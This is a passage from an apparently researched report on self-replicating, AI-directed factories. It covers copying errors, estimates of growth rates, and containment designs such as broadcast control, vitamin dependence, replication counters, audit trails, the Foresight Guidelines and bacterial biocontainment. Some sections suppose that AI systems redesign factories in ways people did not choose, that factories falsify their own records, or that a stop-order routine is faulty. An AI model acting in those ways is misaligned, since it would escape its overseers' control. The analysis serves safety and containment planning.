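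This is a weak basis for a general rule. Kowald sketches the relation between accuracy and copying time without calculating it, and better accuracy might save time by reducing rework. The rule also has to hold for every builder, since one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. A factory on Earth is a different case because its owners would see the later generations within their own lifetimes and would lose money if those generations worked badly.

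### Whether errors would stop runaway growth

Copying errors could stop runaway growth only if they built up soon enough. Twenty doublings multiply a seed about a million times, but over 20 generations random drift reaches only 4.5 times the error of a single copy. Most factories would be closer to the original than that, because older factories are still making copies. If every factory keeps working and makes one copy per doubling time, the average factory after 20 doublings is only ten generations from the seed.

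Even Kowald's assumed 5% loss would act slowly by this standard. If the first copy takes a year, the twentieth generation would arrive after about 38 years instead of 20, by his formula. The delay would give people more time to respond, but 45 generations of doubling would turn one factory into 35 trillion, and lack of material would stop the growth long before errors did. A much larger loss per generation could stop the growth early. At 20%, function would fall below 10% in the eleventh generation.

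AI inspection would weaken the effect further. An AI system could measure each part, compare it with the digital drawing and adjust the tool that made it. It could also choose the most accurate factories to copy. If such corrections recovered half of each copy's shortfall in function, Kowald's 5% loss would no longer lead to collapse, and function would level off at about 95%. If a factory could no longer make a bearing accurately enough, the AI might replace it with a type that needs less precision or redesign the surrounding parts to tolerate the inaccuracy.

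These abilities depend on physical instruments. A gauge that the factory made may have inherited the error it is supposed to detect, and an AI system can't deduce a missing standard of length from inaccurate measurements. Some defects also take time to appear. If a bad alloy cracks after 18 months and copying takes 12, the factory will have made at least one more generation with the same alloy before anyone notices. Inspection was a weakness in the MIT assembler, whose walking failures came mainly from bad steps that it could not detect.

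Nobody has measured how physical errors build up in a real line of replicators. The Johns Hopkins robots worked from finished parts, so there was little opportunity for drift. For now, copying errors could plausibly slow the replication of crude, unsupervised machines, but they are a poor safeguard against AI-directed factories with good instruments.

### Whether errors would make the machines evolve

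In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) recounts a 1983 warning by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that a mutated self-replicating probe might escape the limits on its reproduction and convert the galaxy's matter into copies of itself. They concluded that no sensible civilisation would build such probes. The physicist Frank Tipler had already suggested that engineers could design probes so that any mutated copy would fail to work, and Wiley adds that a simple checksum might be enough to do this.

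Copying errors alone are not enough for evolution by natural selection. Freitas and Merkle list three conditions: the machines must multiply, offspring must resemble their parents, and some differences must be hereditary. The differences must also affect how well the machines survive or multiply. An error that leaves offspring unable to replicate is not passed on.

Most random errors in an engineered machine would stop it working. If an error makes a motor shaft a millimetre wider, the shaft no longer fits its bearing, and the machine would need a matching error in the bearing to work again. Freitas and Merkle contrast this with living things, which evolved through countless small changes that each left a working organism, so many further small changes also work. They also quote the engineer Eric Drexler, who concluded that building a replicator that could evolve would be "a distinct and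 challenging goal". An error in a blueprint tends to affect only the part it describes, whereas an error early in a step-by-step recipe can change everything that follows. Von Neumann preferred recipes because he wanted his machines to evolve.

Wiley also compares probe replication with cell division. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He infers that the risk of one runaway probe is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, even before allowing for good engineering. This assumes that a probe is as well protected per replication as a cell. Cells have several systems for repairing DNA and can destroy themselves when repair fails, and engineers would have to build equivalents.

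Selection would also take time. Suppose normal factories double every year and one in a million has an error that lets it double every 0.9 years. The variant would need about 180 years to become as common as the original. In a runaway that lasted 20 or 30 doublings, it would remain rare.

The dangerous exception is an error that disables a limit on copying. Once the normal factories reach their limit and stop, even a single variant that ignores the limit has no competition and could start a new round of growth. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, finds that counters meant to limit the number of copies are vulnerable to this kind of cancer-like failure. Ellery and Eiben think some divergence is inevitable in a growing population. They leave open whether error correction stops evolution or only slows it, and warn that partial control can create a false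 sense of security.

Mutants might also slow growth. Wiley describes a proposal by the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand that some probes would evolve into predators that feed on the others. He replies that predators could not catch probes that always move outward at full speed. Factories on Earth would not have that defence because they stay in one place, and they contain a lot of refined metal. But a predator would need new sensors, tools and behaviour all at once, which a few random errors are very unlikely to produce.

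An AI system can change a shaft, its bearing and the program that makes them in one step, test the result and issue a new checksum, so it can reach working designs that random errors would almost never find. Checksums and bans on mutation do not prevent this, because a checksum only shows that a file matches the approved version, whether a person or an AI approved it. If AI-directed factories change in ways that people did not choose, deliberate redesign is a more likely cause than accumulated copying errors.

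### Faults that every copy shares

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes in the original. Suppose 1,000 factories each have an independent 1% chance of a serious software fault. About ten will fail, and the rest can carry on and perhaps help to repair them. If all 1,000 run the same software and an update has a 1% chance of containing the fault, the expected number of failures is still ten. But there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all do.

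A shared fault might stop every factory at once, which would end any runaway growth but also cut off whatever people had come to depend on the factories for. Or it might leave them running badly. If an inspection program failed to detect a certain kind of crack, it would approve defective bearings everywhere, and thousands of factories might contain them before the first bearing broke. A fault in the routine that handles stop orders could remain hidden until someone gave one. Checksums would not detect either fault, since each factory would have a perfect copy of the faulty program.

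Factories are more likely to share faults if one AI system runs many of them. The Autofacs, for instance, would all learn from each answer that people gave to one of them, so one wrong answer could affect every unit. Operators could try each update on a few factories first, but the trial would miss faults that appear only after it ends. They could also run several independently written control systems, so that one fault would not affect every factory. People would then have more software to check, and a stop order would have to work on every system.

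## How fast self-replicating industry could grow

How fast a stock of machines can multiply depends on how much of its output goes into new machines, how much machinery that output takes, and how quickly the machinery wears out. In the simplest model, which has only one kind of machine:

*growth rate* = *s* ÷ *k* − *w*

The capital stock (machines and buildings) grows at a yearly rate of *s* ÷ *k* − *w*, where *s* is the share of output that the owners reinvest, *k* is the capital needed for one unit of output a year, and *w* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose $200 million of machinery makes $100 million of new machinery a year, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows at 1 ÷ 2 − 0.1, or 0.4 a year. If new machines start work at once, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or 1.7 years. If the owners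 reinvest only half, the growth rate falls to 0.15 and the doubling time rises to 4.6 years.

Industry today grows far more slowly because people have to staff it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be useless without workers to run them. If AI-directed robots could do all the work, *s* could be much higher.

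### Forethought's two methods

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated the initial doubling time in two ways, in what they call a rough research note. The first compares the physical capital of US manufacturing in 2022 with its value added, which is its sales minus the materials and services it buys. The note gives these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but both should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* data put value added at $2.68 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints the bureau's capital figures, lists $2.81 trillion just for nondurable goods such as food and chemicals, so $5.4 trillion for all manufacturing is plausible.

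The slip does not affect the result, because only the ratio matters. The note also prints the formula upside down. Manufacturing takes about 2.1 years to produce the value of its own capital. If new capital were used immediately, the stock would double in 1.4 years, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar start from two years, then lengthen the time for slow construction and the cost of labour, and shorten it for round-the-clock operation and better management by AI. They end up with roughly a year or less.

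For their second method, Davidson and Hadshar calculated how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes an existing factory whose cost the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, the maker would have to recover each new factory's cost in about one year. Davidson and Hadshar raised the estimate to between one and two years to account for this, then lowered it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

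They put less weight on this second method. At the end of the same appendix they describe the initial doubling time as "a few years", so one year is near the fast end of what they think likely. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

### Von Neumann's maximum growth rate

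In 2022, manufacturing held only about a sixth of the $33.7 trillion of US private capital, excluding housing, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. Factories also need power stations, mines and railways, which would have to multiply too.

An example with two industries shows the effect. A machine plant contains 100 tons of machinery, makes 100 tons a year and uses all the electricity from a power station that contains another 40 tons. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year. If only the plant had to grow, it could put 90 tons a year into growth, a rate of 0.9 a year, and would double in about nine months. If the power station must grow too, replacing wear on their combined 140 tons takes 14 tons a year and leaves 86 for growth. The rate falls to 86 ÷ 140, or 0.61 a year, and the doubling time rises to 1.1 years.

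The owners get this rate only if they divide the 86 tons in the same proportion as the existing stock, 5 parts for machine plants to 2 for power stations. If they put everything into machine plants, the new plants will have no electricity. Von Neumann also worked out the maximum rate at which a whole economy can expand in fixed proportions.

For many industries, let *x* list the output of each, *A* the goods each uses up per unit of output, *D* the goods that replace wear, and *B* the capital goods each must have in place. The maximum growth rate is the *g* that satisfies

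*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

with all outputs positive. Turyshev's condition for closure required a factory to make more than it uses up. Here all of the surplus goes into expansion. Vienneau (2014), in *Even if workers could live on air*, points out that the maximum rate is finite even if wages are zero and robots make the robots.

The data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

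### Binder's estimates

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He assumed that robots and computers replace all workers but production methods otherwise stay the same. Output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If people reinvested half of the output, it could double every 20 months. He measured physical output rather than GDP because he expects prices to change too much for GDP to be meaningful.

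His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of the industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Present operating hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the year, no stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
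| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and computing also has a cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter service, buildings 6 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The 20-month figure appears to leave out construction delays, since the comparable figure with delays is 26 months. In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 at present operating hours, although he writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. The cost could rise more than tenfold, because the estimate he uses for the computing power that matches a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

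In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates. But Binder treats each country as a closed economy, so he implicitly assumes that imported chips and machine tools take the same inputs to make as domestic ones.

His result agrees with Forethought's, but the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method.

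Industry might grow faster with other production methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices, drivers' cabs and other things only human workers need, and uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also finds from older tables that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill employed more people but tied up less capital per ton, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. He estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of these changes are speculative. For example, nobody has shown how cheaply engineers could build each kind of machine for a short life.

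### The first doubling takes longer

An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services cannot switch at once to making machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change while holding people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity takes longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. It doubles in 4.3 years at present operating hours and 2.4 years with plants running round the clock, or about four years once construction delays are included. The second doubling takes only about two more years.

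Binder also uses a simpler model, in which investors build a separate robot economy and reinvest all its output. If they put in 13% of US GDP each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The much smaller investment delays the doubling but does not prevent it, because the robot economy soon supplies most of its own capital. This result holds only if the smaller robot economy has full closure.

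### NASA's million tons a year

Freitas and Zachary projected that NASA's 100-ton lunar seed could lead to an output of about a million tons a year after ten years, and more than 4 billion after 18. Simple yearly doubling gives much less. Setting up the seed takes the first year, so ten years allow nine doublings, which give 2⁹, or 512, factories. At 100 tons a year each, they would make 51,200 tons a year. After 18 years, output would be about 13 million tons a year.

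The higher projection assumes that all the factories cooperate perfectly on each new one. If one factory takes a year to make a copy, two take half a year, three a third, and so on. The time to make *N* copies is then:

*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

When *T* is ten years, *N* is about 12,400 and output is 1.24 million tons. The factories would by then finish a new one every 43 minutes. If a single casting takes an hour to cool, they can't meet that schedule, however many of them cooperate. The formula also seems to leave out the set-up year. With that year included, perfect cooperation gives about 455,000 tons, still nine times the figure for simple doubling.

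Neither calculation allows for wear, and both rely on the NASA team's assumed replication time of one year. Freitas and Zachary also cite a geometrical argument that units packed side by side on flat ground can multiply exponentially for only a few generations. After that, only the units at the edge have room to expand, and growth becomes quadratic. Freitas and Zachary reply that transport corridors could keep the inner units supplied and useful.

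### From a year to days or weeks

Forethought expects the doubling time to shorten as the robots multiply, eventually to days or weeks. The argument relies on learning curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount made so far. Across the whole economy, that total has to double about three times to halve the cost, and in most of the industries Forethought lists, it has to double between one and ten times. If halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate, the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in their number.

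Suppose cost and doubling time both halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. The total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, which never exceeds six, so growth in the model would become infinitely fast after six years. Something else must limit growth, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest energy. At 100 watts each, 100 trillion humanoid robots could run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is a billion times as many as people had built by 2025, or about 30 doublings. By then the doubling time would have fallen from one year to about nine hours, or to about six days if each halving took five doublings.

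They also point to animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complex things can multiply quickly, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, and do not have to build infrastructure such as steelworks. Learning curves measure cost, and a cheaper power station does not necessarily take less time to build. Forethought itself warns that one kind of capital with a slow learning curve could hold back all the rest. Doubling in weeks would probably require very different machines from today's, such as Feynman's miniature workshop, which he thinks could copy itself in five weeks.

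### Construction time

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If machinery would grow at a rate *r* without delay, and each new machine takes a time *τ* to enter service, the actual rate is the *g* that satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*)

With *r* at 1 a year, the stock doubles in 8.3 months without a construction delay and in 11.8 months with a six-month delay. If machinery were ten times as productive, the stock would double in 25 days without the delay and in just over three months with it. More productive machinery therefore cannot bring the doubling time down to weeks unless construction also becomes much faster.

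Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. The average delay between installing materials and putting them to use is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. Even with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's round-the-clock economy would double in about 18 months. AI-directed crews might shorten these delays, but concrete and furnace linings would still need time to cure.

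The recent American boom in factory building gives a rough idea of how fast ordinary industry can expand construction. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series, spending on factory buildings more than doubled in two years, from $82 billion in 2021 to $202 billion in 2023. It then levelled off, reaching $235 billion in 2024 and falling to $219 billion in 2025. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and they measure yearly spending, not the total stock of factories.

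Chip plants are a harder case. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that they could become the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, because they are so complex and take so long to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital and that builders could make up for long delays by starting more plants. He had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that his tables might hide a bottleneck within a larger industry. His reply has the same weakness as the estimates of closure by mass, since a shortage of something that makes up a small share of capital can still stop everything else.

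### Energy and ore

A power source has to produce as much energy as went into making it before it yields a surplus. For today's solar panels, this energy payback time is roughly a year. If all their output went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year and double in 8.3 months. If half the energy went to the rest of the factory, doubling would take 16.6 months. A factory that runs only on solar panels like today's therefore cannot double in weeks. Duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight, can double in a few days, so a factory with better panels might be able to double in weeks.

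Drawing energy from an existing grid avoids this limit at first, and fossil fuels postpone it. But Binder calculates that building up four times today's capital would largely exhaust the world's oil. If plants run around the clock, as he assumes, the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 17 with a full switch to nuclear power, or to about 18 with solar and four hours of battery storage. He later agreed that four hours would not be enough, so the solar figure is optimistic.

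Ore is less of a problem at first. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, and iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is the most difficult of the major metals. The ores miners use contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contain 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would have to use ores with about 0.15%, and that mining would need 3.3 times as much capital per ton of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder concludes that poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

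That estimate covers only the first few doublings. Ten times the present economy is 3.3 doublings away, and extrapolating further is much less reliable. Energy sets a more general limit. People now use about 20 trillion watts, so nine more doublings would bring energy use to the 5% of sunlight in Forethought's calculation. At one doubling a year, exponential growth on Earth could last only about a decade before it reached limits of this size.

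### Work that people still have to do

Full automation is the most important assumption behind all these estimates. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is 4.3 doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

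The argument works if the remaining task is one most people can do, such as sorting cables. If the task is maintaining chipmaking equipment, a lorry driver whose job has been automated would need long training to take it over, and growth could stall much earlier.

AI could also raise output before robots take over physical work. Forethought estimates that AI direction might double individual workers' productivity, triple that of firms through better organisation, and double the number of manual workers as office jobs disappear. Together, these would raise physical output about tenfold, but only once, because the number of people would not grow with the number of machines.

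### Economists' doubts

Most economists expect far slower growth. A RAND model of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. On top of 2% growth, that would mean doubling about every 12 years. Binder argues that forecasts like these implicitly assume that full automation will not happen. His example is a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, which essentially assumes AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level. This is a fair criticism of that estimate, but it does not show that full automation will happen.

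Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assessed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found that many lack numbers. For instance, critics may say that some scarce input will slow growth, without calculating when or by how much. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation could keep growth down, but that it would generally need lasting international coordination.

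Critics also doubt the models themselves. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a more sceptical participant debating Besiroglu argued that simplifications that are harmless in normal times may fail when growth rates are far outside the historical range. Besiroglu replied that growth had already sped up greatly after the spread of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Those precedents show that growth can accelerate, but they took generations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) also questions the models, describing such studies as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

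Part of this criticism does not apply to Binder's tables, because they rest on measured purchases between industries rather than one formula for the whole economy. But the tables cannot show whether anyone would want so much growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand for consumer goods might support only three or four doublings. After that, growth would need another motive, which he thinks competition between companies and countries would provide. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), reasonably commented that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. A doubling time of one to three years is physically plausible if machines can do all the work, while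 doubling in weeks depends on technology that nobody has designed yet.

### How much time people would have

Suppose people notice a group of self-replicating factories when it reaches 1% of the size at which stopping it would cost too much. The group would reach that size after 6.6 more doublings. The last column shows how much it would grow if people took six months to act.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Time from 1% to 100% | Growth in six months |
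| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | Close to Binder's estimate with delays and consumption | 13 years | 19% |
| 1 year | Forethought's initial estimate | 6.6 years | 41% |
| 6 months | Binder's estimate with changed methods | 3.3 years | 2 times |
| 5 weeks | Feynman's Autofac | 8 months | 37 times |
| 1 week | Forethought's later stage | 7 weeks | Passes 100% before people act |

If self-replicating factories took a year or two to double, governments could investigate, negotiate and pass laws while the factories were still a small part of industry. With a doubling time of five weeks, a response that took six months would come when the group of factories was already at 37% of the critical size. With a doubling time of one week, people would need a way to stop the growth ready before it began.

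Earlier detection helps less when growth is fast. Noticing the factories at half the size gains one doubling time of warning, which could be a year or a week. A government that tracked only electricity use could also miss the early growth, because in Binder's model of the transition, machinery and metals double within months while electricity takes years. Orders for machine tools would give an earlier warning, as long as the factories were still buying them from outside suppliers.

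## Containment designed into the machines

Engineers could design a self-replicating factory to stop copying itself unless people regularly take some action to keep it going. This is safer than relying on a stop order, which has to reach the machines and work. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories go on using up the planet's minerals after a war because people can no longer tell them that the war is over. If the factories had needed a regular signal to continue, they would have stopped when people lost the ability to communicate with them.

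Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it neither competes with living things for resources nor uses them as raw material. To achieve this, they mainly recommend keeping the instructions outside the machine and making it depend on a material it cannot get for itself.

### Keeping the instructions outside

In a broadcast architecture, machines act only on signals sent from outside. Unlike von Neumann's machine, the NASA lunar factory and living cells, they carry no complete plan of themselves. In the broadcast system that Freitas and Merkle describe, one central computer stores the plan, works out each step and sends simple commands to many constructors at once. The constructors carry out each command without storing it. Only the constructors replicate, so they can be small and simple. The operator can switch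 them all to a new product by changing the broadcast.

The factory is designed without information closure, meaning that it does not hold all the instructions it needs to copy itself and must receive them by signal from outside. If the signal stops, copying stops, and a constructor removed from the factory has no plan to follow. Ribosomes work in much the same way, with up to ten million in a cell following messages from the nucleus.

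Some designs also supply power from outside the robots. In a 1999 design by the nanotechnology researcher J. S. Hall, which Freitas and Merkle summarise, assembly robots move through a framework of struts that supplies electricity and commands. *Self-Assembling Assemblers*, a 2017 MIT patent application by Gershenfeld, Ghassaei and Langford, describes a similar arrangement for a machine that assembles its own copy. A robot that left the framework would lose both power and instructions. But Hall planned to add switches to the framework in later generations until it became a control system itself. If the factory also built the framework, each extension would bring its own controls, and the safeguard would weaken.

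Practical needs also favor storing some instructions in the machine. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so a robot directed from Earth could not catch a slipping part without some routines of its own. Each stored routine makes the machine less dependent on the broadcast. The NASA team's description of its whole factory would fit on a phone, so designers would have to leave the full plan out deliberately, because memory limits would not keep it out.

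Shubov's factory would need more people to direct it as it grew, so the supply of trained operators would limit its growth. An owner who replaced the operators with AI would remove that limit, even if every machine still took its orders from outside.

### Dependence on an artificial vitamin or fuel

In a vitamin architecture, designers make copying depend on something the machine cannot make and that does not exist in its surroundings. An artificial fuel gives more control than a vitamin part because existing machines also stop without it. A factory that runs out of imported controllers cannot complete a copy, but it can keep making other things until its own controllers wear out.

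Chirikjian argues that importing light items such as computers and lasers is safer as well as more practical. He thinks designers should want the resulting bottleneck, because without one people might fear that the machines would run out of control for generations.

At first this safeguard adds no expense, since nobody knows how to make chips on the Moon. Later it conflicts with the owners' interests, because imports grow as fast as the factory does. The plan by Metzger and colleagues, for example, ends with all electronics made on the Moon. Designers who wanted to keep a vitamin for safety would then have to justify an avoidable expense.

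### Scrambled blueprints, time limits and records

A factory that carries its own plan could encrypt it so that any copying error turns the decoded plan into nonsense. In an ordinary file, one wrong digit might change a shaft from 20 mm to 21 mm and leave everything else intact. Evolution depends on small changes like this that leave a working machine, and encryption would keep copying errors in the blueprint from producing them. The choice of cipher matters because many common ones garble only a short stretch around the error.

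Encryption does not protect against faults that pass from parent to offspring through physical parts. It also does not stop anyone who holds the key from changing the design, and a factory that reads its own encrypted blueprint must contain the key.

A termination date can limit the number of factories, but only if the same date applies to the seed factory and all its descendants. If each factory makes a copy every year and shuts down five years after its own completion, the population still grows. If every factory shuts down ten years after the seed starts work, and their number doubles every year, there can never be more than about 1,000.

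A generation limit uses a counter, which each factory sets one lower in its copies. A factory whose counter stands at zero cannot copy itself. This limits the total only if each factory can also make no more than a set number of copies. With at most *k* copies each and *n* generations after the seed, the largest possible total is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ

Over six generations, two copies each gives 127 factories and five copies each gives 19,531.

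Replication can still be useful under a strict limit. If a 100-ton lunar seed multiplied its mass by 10 to 100, the factor Chirikjian would welcome, it would produce 1,000 to 10,000 tons of equipment, which might be all its owners needed. The argument is weaker for factories on Earth, where an owner who kept copying could outgrow one who stopped.

Replication counters can also fail, as Ellery warned. A physical limit, such as a fixed stock of electronics modules, is more robust because it does not depend on software.

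Audit trails are records of which factory made which copy, when and to what design. They help people notice unauthorised copies and find every descendant of a defective factory, but they do not stop a factory from copying itself. A factory that writes its own records can falsify them, so people need something to check them against. For example, if suppliers have delivered 1,000 controllers and the records list 900 factories, someone has to account for the other 100 controllers.

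### Products that cannot replicate

Most uses of a self-replicating factory do not require its products to replicate. Freitas and Merkle give the example of medical devices, which a factory could make under controlled conditions for doctors to implant. These devices would be simpler, smaller and more efficient than ones that also had to copy themselves. If one escaped or somebody stole it, it could not make more of itself.

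Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, extends the idea to the factory's own equipment. He recommends that each machine do one job, so that outside the factory it would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". He thinks the main risk would then be what people chose to make, such as large quantities of cheap weapons.

But machines that cannot replicate alone may be able to do so together. Hall's factory has only two kinds of machine, one that makes parts and one that assembles them, and together they can make both. The distinction between products and production equipment also fails at industrial scale, because humanoid robots and machine tools, unlike pumps and heart valves, are products that can help build another factory. The rule therefore suits consumer goods much better than the products most useful to an AI-directed industry.

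### The Foresight Guidelines

The best-known attempt to turn these ideas into rules came from people working on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of products with molecular precision. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, with Drexler and Merkle among the participants. Foresight released the first public version of the rules in June 2000, according to its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

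The main rules on replication in the Foresight Institute text are:

- artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment;
- developers should discourage evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system, and mutation outside sealed laboratories;
- any information that a replicator copies should be free of errors;
- designs should limit the spread of replicators and make them traceable;
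- devices should have built-in safety mechanisms, such as artificial fuels or vitamins, dependence on broadcasts, termination dates, and control wiring that keeps subassemblies from working separately.

Compliance was voluntary. The drafters modeled this approach on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed without being required to. They hoped that later versions would be specific enough to enforce, perhaps through laboratory certification, random inspections and insurance requirements. They did not endorse a treaty because, they argued, if 99.99% of developers obeyed a ban, the remaining 0.01% would be the ones to develop the technology.

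The guidelines never had much influence. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Merkle and Freitas, who had helped draft them. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought them perhaps "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that provided for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law provided only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

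In 2004 the Foresight Institute recast the guidelines as scorecards on which developers would rate themselves. The sixth draft, which Jacobstein wrote in April 2006, appears to be the last. He acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to win acceptance for the guidelines. Unlike the NIH rules, which applied to experiments that laboratories were already doing, the Foresight rules covered machines that nobody could build. The guidelines are therefore a useful list of safeguards but provide no evidence that the safeguards work.

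### The case for banning other designs

Freitas and Merkle go further than voluntary rules and want national and international law to prohibit any artificial replicator that is not inherently safe. They oppose a total ban because people already depend on many replicators, including crops, livestock, yeast and, since 1982, engineered bacteria that make human insulin. They think designers could make the chance of a malfunction as low as they like by combining dozens of safeguards. If criminals or rogue states built unsafe machines anyway, people could use mechanical equivalents of today's defences against harmful organisms.

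Like repeated inspections, combined safeguards work this well only if they fail independently. They will not fail independently if somebody sets out to disable them all. Jacobstein concedes that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" can circumvent most built-in controls.

Freitas and Merkle's definition also does not suit large factories well. A solar-powered factory that spread across farmland would compete with plants for sunlight, so it would not meet the definition even if it followed every command. A factory in a barren desert might meet the definition and still make weapons for a malicious owner.

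### Evidence from engineered bacteria

Nobody has tested these safeguards on a self-replicating factory, but biologists have measured how well a similar dependence contains bacteria. They have used the method since the early days of gene cloning, when they created a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could not make certain compounds it needed to survive, according to *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety*.

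In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design* (2015), Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues made *E. coli* depend on bipA, a synthetic amino acid. They redesigned essential enzymes to fold and work properly only with bipA in their cores. They then spread the bacteria on plates without bipA and counted the colonies, each of which came from a cell that had escaped the dependence.

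The team's best strain with two redesigned enzymes produced no colonies for three days, but weak ones appeared within a week. In all three escapees they sequenced, a mutation had disabled the cell's main system for destroying misfolded proteins, which the team had not altered. The faulty enzymes therefore probably lasted long enough to do some work. After the team changed the design to block this route, no colonies appeared in 14 days. The test could have detected escape by about one cell in 450 billion.

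Another escape mutation, in a strain with one redesigned enzyme, did not slow growth while bipA was available, so it could have spread unnoticed until somebody withdrew the bipA. A factory might likewise lose its dependence on a vitamin without anyone knowing, unless people sometimes cut off the supply as a test.

Making bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient also contained them better than making them depend on a natural one. Mandell and colleagues made another strain depend on a compound found in bacterial cell walls, and about nine cells in a billion escaped. Removing a second gene, so that the strain needed two natural compounds, made almost no difference. When the team added the remains of dead bacteria to the broth, these strains got enough nutrients to grow, but the strains that depended on the artificial nutrient, bipA, did not. Similarly, scrapped machines could supply a factory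 with the chips it depends on, if those chips were still usable.

Escape rates vary greatly between designs. The NIH's ceiling is one cell in 100 million, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. In *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*, a weaker design produced one escaped cell for every 71,000 cell divisions. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports rates of about 2 to 29 in a million for 18 strains that depend on the drug theophylline, but most were at the limit of detection, so the true rates may be lower. *A Methodology for the Assessment and Prioritization of Genetic Biocontainment Technologies* notes that most studies do not measure escape for longer than several days.

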